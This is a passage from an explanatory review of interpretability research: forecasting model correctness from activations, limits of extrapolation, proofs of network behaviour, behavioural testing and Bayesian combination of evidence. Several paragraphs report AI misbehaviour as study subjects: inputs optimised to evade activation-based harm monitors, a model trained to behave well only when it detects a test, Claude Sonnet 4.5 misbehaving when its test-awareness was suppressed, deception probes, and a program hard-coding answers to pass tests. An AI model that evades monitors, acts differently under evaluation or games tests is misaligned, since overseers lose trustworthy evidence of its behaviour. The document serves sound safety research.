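| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | New labels for the options; an extra option saying "The correct answer is A" |
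| UnlearnHP | Follow an instruction to reveal nothing about Harry Potter | Longer passages; a reworded question |

In the first task, the model reads text such as "Alice and Bob were working at the school. Alice decided to give a book to" and should answer "Bob". Earlier work had shown that language models do this partly by computing whether the correct name came first or second. Huang and colleagues located this variable by swapping activations between pairs of familiar sentences and searching for those that changed the answer from the first name to the second.

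They then gave the model a new sentence, for example one with Chinese names, and it answered with the second name. To check the answer, they copied the position variable from this run into runs on several familiar sentences that the model had already got right. If the copied variable makes the model give the second name in those sentences too, the new run computed a position in the usual way and used it, and the answer is probably right. If it has no consistent effect, the model probably reached the answer in some other way. The researchers call this *counterfactual simulation*.

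They compared it with two simpler methods. One uses the model's *confidence score*, the probability it assigned to the words of its own answer. The other is an ordinary probe, trained on right and wrong answers, that reads activations at a convenient place such as the last word of the question. AUC here measures how reliably a method ranks right answers above wrong ones.

On familiar inputs, the simpler methods often did as well as counterfactual simulation. On PriceTag, the probe scored 0.955 and the simulation 0.907. When the researchers changed the currency sign, the probe fell to 0.627 and the best confidence-based method scored 0.631, while the simulation scored 0.856. With Chinese names, the simulation scored 0.997 and the best confidence-based method 0.767. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings, and across all ten it raised the average AUC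 by 13.84 percent over earlier methods.

Another experiment on RAVEL varied the size of the change. For each question, the researchers showed the model two example cities in the same country, then asked about a city in another country.

| Country of the examples | Model's accuracy | Confidence score (AUC) | Counterfactual simulation (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
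| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

If Vietnamese examples had been available, nobody would have needed to look inside the model. The confidence score became less useful as the model made more mistakes, which is when users most need a warning.

The method helped little on tasks where researchers knew little about how the model reaches its answers. MMLU covers everything from abstract algebra to international law, and the only mechanism Huang and colleagues could use was the one for choosing among lettered options. With the extra misleading option, the simulation scored 0.810 against 0.770 for the confidence score, and they conclude that causal methods have no real advantage on MMLU. On longer Harry Potter passages, the best confidence score did better than the simulation, at 0.931 against 0.860. The simulation also requires several extra runs of the model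 for every answer, and the researchers did not try it on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama because it would have taken too much computing.

Huang and colleagues test whether the model's usual mechanism is still in place and undisturbed, but not whether it gives right answers on the new inputs. They ensured that it would by choosing changes that did not affect how the task should be solved. If the correct method had changed too, the old mechanism could have worked normally and passed their check while giving a wrong answer.

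### Before the input arrives, or while the model runs

Li and colleagues forecast the network's behaviour on unfamiliar strings without running it on any of them, which is extrapolation in the strict sense. The method used by Huang and colleagues is not, because they needed the model's activations on a new input before they could judge anything. It is more like scanning a stroke patient's brain before giving aspirin, since researchers examine the decisive step in the very case they want to know about.

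A hospital choosing between two AI models with the same test scores wants a forecast of how they will behave, because it has to decide before the difficult patients arrive. A doctor who already has an answer on her screen would rather have a check on that answer. A check at run time can work even in conditions nobody foresaw, as long as researchers have located the mechanism for the task. But it doesn't give an advance estimate of how often the model will fail, and it helps only if someone can do something else when the check casts doubt on an answer.

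*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It notes that most probes predict properties of the current run, such as whether the answer is false or the model will refuse a request. The paper instead tries to predict what a reasoning model would do in other runs, for example whether it would give the same answer if asked again. Repeating each run many times would show this but takes a lot of computation, so the researchers do the repetitions once, to train a forecaster that then needs only a single run.

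### Does a predictive sign have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues think that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. Their results support this for the task they tested. Many features of Llama's activations predicted correct answers on familiar inputs, but few still did so on changed inputs, and most of those few affected the answer.

Some activations in early layers strongly affected the model's answer but were poor predictors of whether it would be right, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it gets the answer wrong. For example, if a model asked which country a city is in always registers the city's name but sometimes retrieves the wrong country, checking that it registered the name will not reveal the error.

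Li and colleagues show that a part of a network also doesn't need to cause a behaviour to predict it. The question-forming networks are the clearer example, because the attention heads that predicted whether a network would follow the structure of sentences had no effect on whether it did. A falling barometer predicts a storm in the same way. Whatever happened in training to make a network follow sentence structure presumably also tended to produce these heads.

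A sign of this kind is reliable only while the common cause keeps producing both the sign and the behaviour. In the bracket experiment, the hierarchical head's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when the networks came from an unfamiliar combination of settings. The sign would also be a bad training target. A developer who trained networks to have sign-matching heads, hoping to get the nesting rule, might repeat the mistake of the doctors who suppressed extra heartbeats.

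Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that findings about the inside of a model will carry over to new conditions only if researchers state which causal claim they are making and have the kind of evidence that claim needs. For example, if a probe can tell from a model's activations that it is about to refuse a harmful request, those activations contain information about refusal. If changing them makes the model refuse, researchers also know that they can control refusal on the requests they tried. Neither result shows that they have found the only mechanism, or that it will still produce a refusal when someone tries a new way around the model's safeguards. In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half of 186 claims could be read as stronger than the evidence for them.

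They are right that successful prediction on one set of inputs does not explain where prediction will fail. Li and colleagues can reply that causal experiments have the same limitation, since the effects of their own ablations on familiar strings did so little to predict the effects on unfamiliar ones. The better evidence for the causal approach is Huang and colleagues' comparison, in which predictions based on features with a causal role lost less accuracy when the inputs changed. But the comparison mostly covers one small language model, and it uses tasks that researchers already partly understood.

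### Larger models and harder tests

Results from 2026 are mixed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five probes for deception. In the training data, the honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in the instructions before them. Three of the probes had a perfect AUC of 1.000 on familiar data, but the best probe reached 0.722 on two unfamiliar sets combined.

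The average combines very different scores on two test sets. On the set where instructions again determined what counted as a lie, all but one of the probes scored above 0.95. On the other, where the deception lay in what the model wrote, none scored above 0.706. The probes had apparently learned to recognise one way of setting up a lie. A similar probe by another group, on a version of Llama with 70 billion adjustable numbers, scored 0.964 on the second set. The paper suggests that larger models represent truth and falsehood more clearly, although the two experiments may have differed in more than model size.

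Knowledge that seems hidden inside a model can sometimes be found in its output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a language model had to say whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and it said yes every time. A probe on its activations, trained only on arguments of other logical forms, distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96. But the model's preference for "yes" over "no" was also stronger when the conclusion was valid. If the preference were about 9 points for valid conclusions and 7 for invalid ones, for example, answering yes above 0 would mean always answering yes, while raising the cutoff to 8 would usually give the right answer. Refitting the cutoff raised the model's accuracy from chance to 81 percent without using its activations.

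Any method that looks inside a model should therefore have to beat the best use of the model's output scores. Huang and colleagues' comparison mostly avoids this problem, because an AUC depends only on how a score ranks the answers, not on the cutoff.

Attention patterns, the evidence that Li and colleagues used, also carry information in models that people use for real work. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the patterns inside language models for programming as pictures and analyses them with a network designed for images. The patterns alone were enough to classify whether the models' predictions were correct. This again checks a run that has already happened, whereas a forecast would have to use the patterns on familiar code to identify the kinds of program on which the model will go wrong.

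The most direct test of forecasting how large models will behave is a competition described in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026). Entrants receive a hard mathematical problem, an AI model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still be right on most of the changed versions. For example, the organisers can change the side lengths in a problem about a triangle and calculate the new answer automatically. They report that such changes can mislead strong models, including GPT 5.2.

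The competition uses 180 problems, half of them never published, and keeps 30 secret for the final test. With at least eight AI models, that makes roughly 240 test cases. Before it opened, the organisers tried two simple methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. A probe that reads the activations at the end of the problem was right 58 percent of the time, and a method based on the model's confidence while it reasons was right 69 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. Each figure is uncertain by 7 to 10 points, so the probe may be hardly better than guessing, and the gap between the two methods could be due to chance.

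The rules allow entrants to use output probabilities and other outside statistics as well as activations, so a winning entry will not necessarily show that looking inside the model helped. Ranked teams have to report their methods, which should make it possible to tell whether it did. The organisers plan to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026.

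## What does a partial understanding of an AI model justify?

Researchers who predict an AI model's answers from its activations usually understand only a small part of what the model computes. Partial understanding can still support a conclusion. For example, toxicologists concluded that aflatoxin causes cancer in people although nobody had traced every step from the poison to a tumour. How widely such a conclusion applies depends on what the unexplained part might do.

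### One network, two sets of inputs

In animal research, the extrapolator's circle arises because scientists study one species and want to know about another. With an AI model, researchers test a network on some inputs and want to know what it will do on others. The network's parts are the same in both cases, so the circle seems to disappear. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, list other advantages over biology. Developers know the network's design, its training data and all its weights, and they can change any part and record all the consequences.

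The circle returns because a network can run different computations on different inputs. A common kind of unit in a neural network passes a number on if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Suppose a tiny network returns *x* + 5 × max(0, *x* − 100). The second term is zero for every input up to 100, so a researcher who recorded the network's activity on those inputs would conclude that it returns each number unchanged, but it returns 160 when given 110.

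Anyone can see this in a formula with two terms. But 300 such units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and large models have millions of units. Many combinations may never occur, but nobody can list the ones that do. To show that an explanation holds on untested inputs, researchers need to know which parts will be active there, but they had hoped to learn this from the explanation.

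For a single new input, researchers can run the network and look at what it computes, as Huang and colleagues did. To predict its behavior on a whole class of inputs, they need some reason to expect the same computation throughout the class. Toxicologists had such a reason, because earlier comparisons had shown where species tend to differ. Researchers who study neural networks have far fewer comparisons to draw on.

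### Present, used and not overridden

Suppose researchers find a mechanism in a language model that makes it refuse requests for help with weapons. They may want to claim that the mechanism is present, that the model will use it on a new kind of request, such as one in another language, and that nothing else in the model will override it.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that even establishing that a mechanism is present takes several steps. Researchers who know that a part of a model affects its answer still have to find out what that part does. To do so, they have to predict where else in the network removing it should have effects, and where it should have none.

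Knowing that a model contains a certain mechanism can be enough to justify a warning. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not suggested that this would happen. Researchers also found units in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words, which makes the mistake easy to explain and predict. An airport that planned to scan for weapons with a similar model would have good reason to worry that labels could mislead it.

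Suppose the developers then disabled those units and wanted to certify the repaired model. They would have to show that no other route leads from written words to the classification, including through all the parts of the model that nobody has explained.

Explaining most of a model's behaviour does little to support such a claim. An account of the refusal mechanism could correctly predict the model's response to 999,999 of a million test requests and miss the one where something else overrides the mechanism. By the 3/*n* rule, even a perfect score would only bound the rate of overrides at about three in a million, and only for requests drawn in the same way as the tests. People who want help with a weapon do not choose their requests at random, and they will repeat any wording that works.

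In 2024, Bailey and colleagues tested monitors that read a model's activations to detect harmful output. They optimised inputs to make the model comply with harmful requests while its activations looked harmless. The model still complied more than 90 percent of the time, but the monitors missed nearly all of its harmful answers. The monitors recognised only some of the activations that could accompany such answers.

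### Parts that take over

Removing part of a network can understate how much the part matters, because the rest of the network may compensate. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, on factual questions. They measured how much each layer contributed directly to the answer, and then how much worse the answer became without that layer. The two measurements differed because later layers typically made up about 70 percent of the drop. This happened even though the developers had not used dropout, a training method that switches parts off at random and so encourages backups.

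If a layer contributes 10 points to the right answer's score and other layers restore 7 when it is removed, the score falls by only 3. A researcher who relied on the removal alone would underestimate the layer's contribution. Hu and colleagues note that the amount other layers restore varies between inputs. If they restored only 2 points on another input, the score would fall by 8. Li and colleagues suspected backups of this kind in their bracket networks.

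Backup parts can make a network more robust, as they do an aircraft, but they also make it harder to draw conclusions from removing a part. If a model still behaves well after researchers remove a part, that part may be essential on other inputs. If removing a part stops a harmful behaviour, another part may still produce that behaviour on other inputs.

Neuroscientists have found backups by disabling several parts together. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in an area on each side of the brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended, so each side could restore the other.

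The number of tests this method requires grows quickly in a neural network, as it does for combinations of drugs. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers often study, has 144 attention heads, which can form 487,344 different groups of three.

### Findings that did not carry over

Other findings have failed when the data changed. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a study of BERT, an older language model. Researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one unit. When they used a different dataset, the unit responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence.

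Researchers studying the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla spent months identifying a group of parts that seemed to carry out a particular task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so some other part of the model must also have been involved.

Many researchers now study a model's activations with *sparse autoencoders*, additional networks that rewrite the activations as combinations of a few items from a long list of *features*. The researchers hope that each feature will have a recognisable meaning. Hu and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained separately on the same model may differ in their individual features, although the overall range of activity the features cover is more stable. They add that different models, or one model at different stages of training, may use similar procedures but carry them out with different parts. A claim about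 the procedure may therefore carry over even when a claim about a particular part does not.

Researchers can also look for findings that depend less on the data. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts that performs a task on its own. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a way to find circuits that are guaranteed to stay the same under a limited number of changes to the examples used to find them. When tested on a harder collection of photographs, circuits found this way on ordinary photographs were up to 56 percent more accurate than those found by standard methods. This improvement is an experimental result that the guarantee doesn't cover, and nobody has proved that it will extend to a third collection.

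### Proving what a network will do

A mathematical proof can rule out an override, because it covers everything the network could do on a stated set of inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied whether understanding a network makes such a proof easier. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

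Each network had a single attention head. The researchers found that the head gives larger numbers more weight, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies the numbers it weights into the output. If the input is 12, 50, 7, 30, nearly all the weight goes to 50, and the network outputs 50. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Without knowing how the network works, one could still prove how accurate it is by running it on every input, which takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Knowing its structure allows a much shorter proof. The head's contribution is a weighted average of what it copies from each number. So, for a given largest number and last number, if the network is right when the remaining numbers are all 12s and right when they are all 7s, it is also right when they are a mixture of the two. The proof then needs to check only inputs with at most three different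 numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

An even shorter proof uses the finding that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size. It groups together all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for the group as a whole.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
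| Also treat much smaller numbers as a group | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without tracking how two parts vary together | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows show how understanding can improve a guarantee without making the proof longer. Suppose part A of a calculation adds 0 points to the right answer when the largest number is 30 and 10 points when it is 50, while part B does the reverse. The total is always 10. A proof that takes the worst value of each part separately guarantees only 0, because it combines A's value at 30 with B's value at 50. Someone who knows that B depends mainly on the largest number can include that dependence when calculating A's worst case, and so guarantee close to 10.

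An ablation typically sets the unexplained parts to zero or an average, but a proof has to assume that those parts do as much damage as they could. If the network still gives the right answer under that assumption, no mechanism hidden in those parts can change the answer on that input.

The same assumption makes short proofs weak. Gross and colleagues tried to simplify each of the tables of numbers that the network multiplies to calculate attention, leaving a small error in each. The actual errors largely cancelled, but the researchers could not show this with a short proof. They had to allow for the worst case, which was orders of magnitude larger than the real error and made the guarantee worthless. For example, if 1,000 errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is typically about 32, but a proof must allow for 1,000 unless it can rule out that they all have the same sign. Gross and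 colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

The guarantees also concern average accuracy. A bound of 95.3 percent does not rule out errors on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, even though the network gets nearly all inputs right. This may be good enough for finding the largest of four numbers, but not for showing that a model will never give a dangerous answer.

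For a network this small, trying every input gives a better guarantee than any of the shorter proofs. Those proofs become useful when there are too many inputs to try. If the network read ten numbers instead of four, there would be more than a billion billion inputs, but by the researchers' formula, the work of checking inputs with at most three different numbers would grow only about sixfold.

### Larger networks and narrower promises

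Since 2024, researchers have applied the method to a few harder tasks. One is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers had already spent years studying small networks that do this, but according to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), earlier accounts either left one kind of layer unexplained or described it by listing its output for every input, and such a list cannot shorten a proof.

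*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers a broader family of operations that includes modular addition. A program first builds an idealised network that works exactly as the researchers' explanation describes. It then calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network and how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 points and no score differs by more than 2, the real network must still score the right answer at least 1 point above any other. This method gave useful guarantees for a majority of the networks tested.

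More detailed explanations have produced better guarantees, but people still write the proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to applying such proofs to larger models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that shorter proofs also tend to give looser bounds. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) still described proofs of this kind as limited to small models.

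Some researchers therefore look for guarantees about part of a network, or about a limited set of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software for verifying neural networks to find circuits that provably agree with the whole network across a continuous region of inputs, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given one. Such a region contains far more images than anyone could test. But according to *Certified Circuits*, the software limits the method to small networks and simple image datasets, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs.

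*BlockCert* (2025) proposes a certificate for each block of a transformer and a way to combine these into one for the whole model. The combined certificate summarises how well the extracted mechanisms reproduce the model's behaviour when researchers replay it. The certificate makes an explanation easier for others to check, but it is much weaker than a proof about every possible prompt.

Software engineers work with limited guarantees. They cannot prove that a web browser will never crash, but they can prove that a particular routine never writes outside its own memory. Similarly, if a model reads only a date and an amount from a payment form, engineers could state exactly which inputs it may receive and perhaps prove something about all of them. Nobody can define the inputs of an open conversation that precisely. Engineers also have to define a wrong output mathematically, which is easy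 when the task is to find the largest of four numbers and very hard when the task is to avoid harmful advice.

### Can understanding provide assurance?

Many advocates of interpretability expect it to provide assurance without a complete proof. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in an April 2025 essay that within five to ten years researchers might be able to examine AI models as doctors examine patients with MRI scans. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Reaching that goal would be a great improvement, but a method that detects most problems cannot show that a particular model has none.

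Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires knowing how the parts of a system work together, because nobody can test every input. Their main example is a set of studies of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Researchers found that one part of the network, with more than 50,000 weights, detects curves by a method they could describe in a few sentences. They then built a curve detector from this description, and it worked. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, in Mayo's sense, because a wrong description would probably have produced a detector that failed. The test is strong evidence that InceptionV1 contains the mechanism the researchers described, but it does not show what else in the network affects the final classification.

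Hendrycks and Hiscott think that trying to explain AI models through their internal mechanisms is misguided. They doubt that anyone could reduce the terabytes of weights in the most advanced models to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If this were possible, they argue, people could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place. Any short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

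The curve detector is evidence against part of this argument, since a short description can be accurate for one task even if no short description covers the whole network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that explaining a mechanism doesn't have to start from its smallest parts. Biologists describe mechanisms in cells, organs and whole animals, and the most useful level depends on the purpose. But the point about unusual cases still holds. Gross and colleagues' results support it even for a network with one attention head, because their shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees.

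Hendrycks and Hiscott also judge interpretability by its record. Besides the findings that failed to carry over, they report that Google DeepMind gave this research lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. They prefer to study and adjust patterns of activity across many units, partly because models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. By their account, this method has had practical successes. But it has the same difficulty showing that something is absent from a model. Someone who finds a pattern that accompanies dishonest answers and suppresses it still has to show that the model cannot give dishonest answers without it.

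Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2025 essay titled *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current methods leave too much of a network unexplained to rule out deception, and are unlikely to become reliable enough to depend on alone. He still thought them worth pursuing as one safeguard among several, since an imperfect method can catch problems that others miss.

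### What behaviour leaves open

If understanding is so incomplete, developers might do better to test what a model does. In *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) recommend studying AI systems as biologists study animals, by changing their surroundings and watching how they respond. They imagine two AI systems that each fix a faulty program. One writes in the right answers for the tested cases, while the other corrects the underlying fault. Both programs then pass every test, like the two adding programs, but someone who examines the changes can tell them apart.

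Cherep, Singh and Maes regard interpretability as a useful complement, but think it is hard to predict a network's behaviour across many settings from findings about its parts. They also warn that failing to detect a capacity does not show that it is absent. This warning applies to behavioural tests as much as to interpretability.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a limit on what tests can show. He imagines AI agents crossing a grid that contains deadly lava. Guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the layouts in real use. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. Another steers by the guardrails and fails without them. A third takes the safe path if there are many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. All three pass the tests, and testing them on more layouts of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

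The general result is that a finite set of tests cannot show what a model would do elsewhere if its behaviour can depend on some cue that distinguishes tests from use. The cue can be any reliable difference, so the model does not need to recognise that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model to comply when a prompt made clear that it was a test and to behave differently when the prompt only implied this. The experiment shows that such a model is possible, but not that ordinary training often produces one.

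He also shows how testers can limit the problem. Let *I* be the information that the model's input carries about whether the model is being tested. The probability of any kind of action can differ between testing and use by at most √(2*I*). If *I* is 0.02, the difference is at most 20 percentage points. If the input reveals a test with certainty, *I* is about 0.69 and the formula allows any difference. Tests are therefore more useful when they closely resemble real use, though designing them requires knowing what real use will look like.

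Looking inside the model might directly reveal that it depends on such a cue. Santos-Grueiro thinks this is promising but that nobody has yet shown how to tell whether an internal sign indicates good behaviour in general or only under test conditions. Williams and colleagues add that internal evidence cannot replace behavioural evidence, because researchers can learn what an internal part does only by observing its effects on behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still find it unclear whether current internal methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural methods miss.

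Developers have nevertheless begun to use internal evidence when they assess a model for release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report it published with the model in September 2025, describes an experiment on the kind of cue that concerns Santos-Grueiro. Researchers found activity inside the model that accompanied artificial-looking test scenarios. When they suppressed it, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This is good evidence that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on that activity, and it gave Anthropic a reason to trust its ordinary test results less. But the researchers could suppress only the activity they had found, so the experiment cannot show how the model would behave if nothing in it distinguished a test from real use.

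## How can a record and an understanding of the mechanism be combined?

Anthropic's researchers used what they found inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge how much weight to give its good test results. They did this informally, but people willing to express their doubts as probabilities can combine the two kinds of evidence with *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

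### Inspecting an adding program

Suppose a user has one of the two adding programs and thinks it equally likely that it looks its answers up in a table and that it works them out column by column. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | columns) / P(evidence | table)

Both possible programs were certain to produce the perfect record on four-digit sums, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1.

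She cannot read code, so she asks an inspector to examine the program. He reports "algorithm" for 90 percent of programs that work their answers out and mistakenly for 20 percent of tables. If he reports "algorithm" for hers, that report is 90/20, or 4.5, times as likely if the program works its answers out as it is if the program is a table. The odds become 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 82 percent.

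Suppose also that an algorithm gets 99 percent of long sums right and a table gets 1 percent right. Before the inspection, the user should have expected 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 1 = 50 percent of the answers to long sums to be right. Afterwards she should expect 0.82 × 99 + 0.18 × 1, or about 81 percent. If the inspector had reported "table", her estimate would have dropped to 12 percent.

This calculation assumes that every algorithm is sound. But a program can add by columns and still fail on long sums, for example because it stores the total in too small a space. An inspector who looks only at the adding steps can't tell such a program from a sound one. Suppose the user gives this possibility 10 percent and takes it from the share of algorithms:

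| Program | Before the inspection | Chance of the report "algorithm" | After that report | Right on long sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound algorithm | 40% | 90% | 65% | 99% |
| Faulty algorithm | 10% | 90% | 16% | 1% |
| Table | 50% | 20% | 18% | 1% |

Her expected accuracy on long sums is now 65 percent instead of 81, because the understanding she relies on is incomplete. A better inspector of the same kind could recover only some of those 16 points. Even if he never confused an algorithm with a table, one algorithm in five would still be faulty, and she could expect only 79 percent. She could expect more only if somebody looked at how the program stores its total.

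She could also work out a single long sum by hand. If the program gets that sum right, the odds that the program is sound are multiplied by 99, so a probability of 40 percent rises to more than 98 percent. People may learn more from checking even one or two cases of the new kind than from an inspection, which they need most when they can't check any such cases.

### The inspector's own record

The figures of 90 and 20 percent also come from a track record, since somebody must have shown the inspector programs whose workings they already knew and counted his mistakes. Because this record covers inspections and not sums, the user can apply it to sums of a length that nobody has checked. But it has the usual limits of a record, so if the inspector was tested only on short programs, it sets no bound on his mistakes with long ones.

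Researchers who look inside AI models can build such a record by predicting how a model will handle a new kind of input and then checking. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that claims about a model's insides must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Li and colleagues tested such predictions on two groups of small networks. Among the bracket networks, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head leaned toward the nesting rule, but about a third of the networks that leaned that way had no such head. In the networks that turn statements into questions, the comparable sign was right 76 percent of the time and missed 15 percent of the networks it should have identified. Of the heads that were hierarchical on familiar strings, 77 percent were still hierarchical on unfamiliar ones.

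A figure such as 96 percent may not hold for a new group of networks, because it depends on how common the nesting rule is. If half of the bracket networks had leaned towards the rule, the sign would have appeared in about 3 percent of the others. In a group where only one network in twenty followed the rule, a forecaster who relied on the sign would be right just 56 percent of the time, even if the sign appeared as often in each kind of network as before.

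An inspection can also fail to recognize a sound network. Programmers usually check nested brackets with a stack, a list from which the last item added is the first removed, so researchers might look for attention that works like one. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) found that networks which handled brackets well typically lacked this pattern. If the pattern appeared in 10 percent of sound networks and 2 percent of unsound ones, finding it would multiply the odds of soundness by 5, but not finding it would reduce them by only about 8 percent.

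*Pando* (2026) tested several methods on 80 models that made decisions about buying a car from ten facts, such as its condition and colour. The researchers knew which facts each model used. One method based on sparse autoencoders mentioned condition 110 times and colour never, and whether a model used a fact made little difference to how often the method mentioned it. By Bayes' rule, its reports are therefore almost no evidence of which facts a model used. Another method, relp, scored the facts that a model used three to five times as high as the facts that it ignored. It also identified the right facts better than a method that only sampled the model's answers. Its lead was largest with only three to five samples, so in this test examining the mechanism helped most when the record was short.

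Two methods can also use the same knowledge of a mechanism with very different success. Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with a method that needs less computation. This method reads the variable that records whether the correct name came first or second, and checks how clearly the variable takes one of its usual values. With Chinese names, it had an AUC of 0.611, against 0.997 for the simulation. They suggest that when two candidate locations for a mechanism pass the usual causal tests equally well, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts right answers.

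### Testing and proof in safety engineering

Safety engineers have combined the two grounds for decades in *two-legged arguments*, which support one claim with two separate lines of evidence. One line is often testing, which gives the system a record. The other is often *verification*, a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, which relies on knowing the code. The safety case for the software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had two legs, although they were not simply testing and proof.

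Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, explain why engineers want both a record and an understanding of the mechanism. If a protection system responds correctly to 4,603 test demands, an engineer can be 99 percent confident that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand demands, as long as the tests resemble real use. If she is only 99 percent sure that they do, her doubt about the claim rises to about 2 percent, and more tests of the same kind can never bring it below 1 percent. A proof that the system meets its specification has a different weakness, because it is worthless if the specification does not describe what the system should do.

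In one of their examples, there is a 10 percent chance that the tests do not resemble real use and a 10 percent chance that the specification is wrong. Even if the tests do resemble real use, they leave 10 percent doubt. Assuming the worst whenever an assumption fails, the doubt left by each line of evidence is:

- testing alone: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19 percent
- proof alone: 10 percent
- both, if the two assumptions are independent: 0.1 × 0.19 = 1.9 percent

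Bloomfield and Littlewood do not find it believable that the two assumptions are independent. An engineer who found out that her tests did not resemble real use would wonder whether she had misunderstood other things too, including the specification. Suppose both assumptions fail together 5 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. The doubt is then 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 5.5 percent, nearly three times what it would be if they were independent. They also warn that for more than a century physicists were too confident about how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light, even though research groups all over the world were checking one another.

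Testing can also refute a proof, because a single failure shows that a program has faults even if the proof seemed to rule them out. The test results may still support a weaker claim. For example, one failure in 6,636 demands still gives 99 percent confidence that the system fails less than once in a thousand demands.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) gives a probability model that includes the dependence between testing a program and proving that it meets its specification. The tests rely on an *oracle*, which decides whether the system's response to each test was right. The oracle and the specification both come from somebody's idea of what the system should do. If engineers have the wrong pressure in mind for shutting down a reactor, the proof shows that the program follows the wrong rule exactly, and the oracle marks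 its wrong responses as right.

In one example, an expert gives the specification and the oracle an 80 percent chance each of being right. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance that both are wrong, compared with 4 percent if the errors were independent. A successful proof leaves her with 12 percent doubt, and 4,602 tests without a failure leave her with 7.4 percent. Together they leave 6.2 percent, whereas multiplying the two doubts would give 0.9 percent. With different numbers, proof and tests each leave 12 percent doubt. Together they leave 4.5 percent, which is much less than either alone but about three times the 1.4 percent that multiplication would give.

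Tests that show no failures can even lower confidence in a system. Suppose an expert is almost sure that a system fails about 4 times in 10,000 demands, within the limit of one in a thousand. She should then expect about seven failures in 17,921 tests. If the oracle reports none, either the system is better than she thought or the oracle is missing failures. In Littlewood and Wright's example, her probability that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6 to 47 percent. She also thinks that a faulty oracle usually goes with a wrong specification, and that a system built to a wrong specification probably fails far more often. Her confidence that the system meets the limit therefore falls from 99.6 to 66.8 percent.

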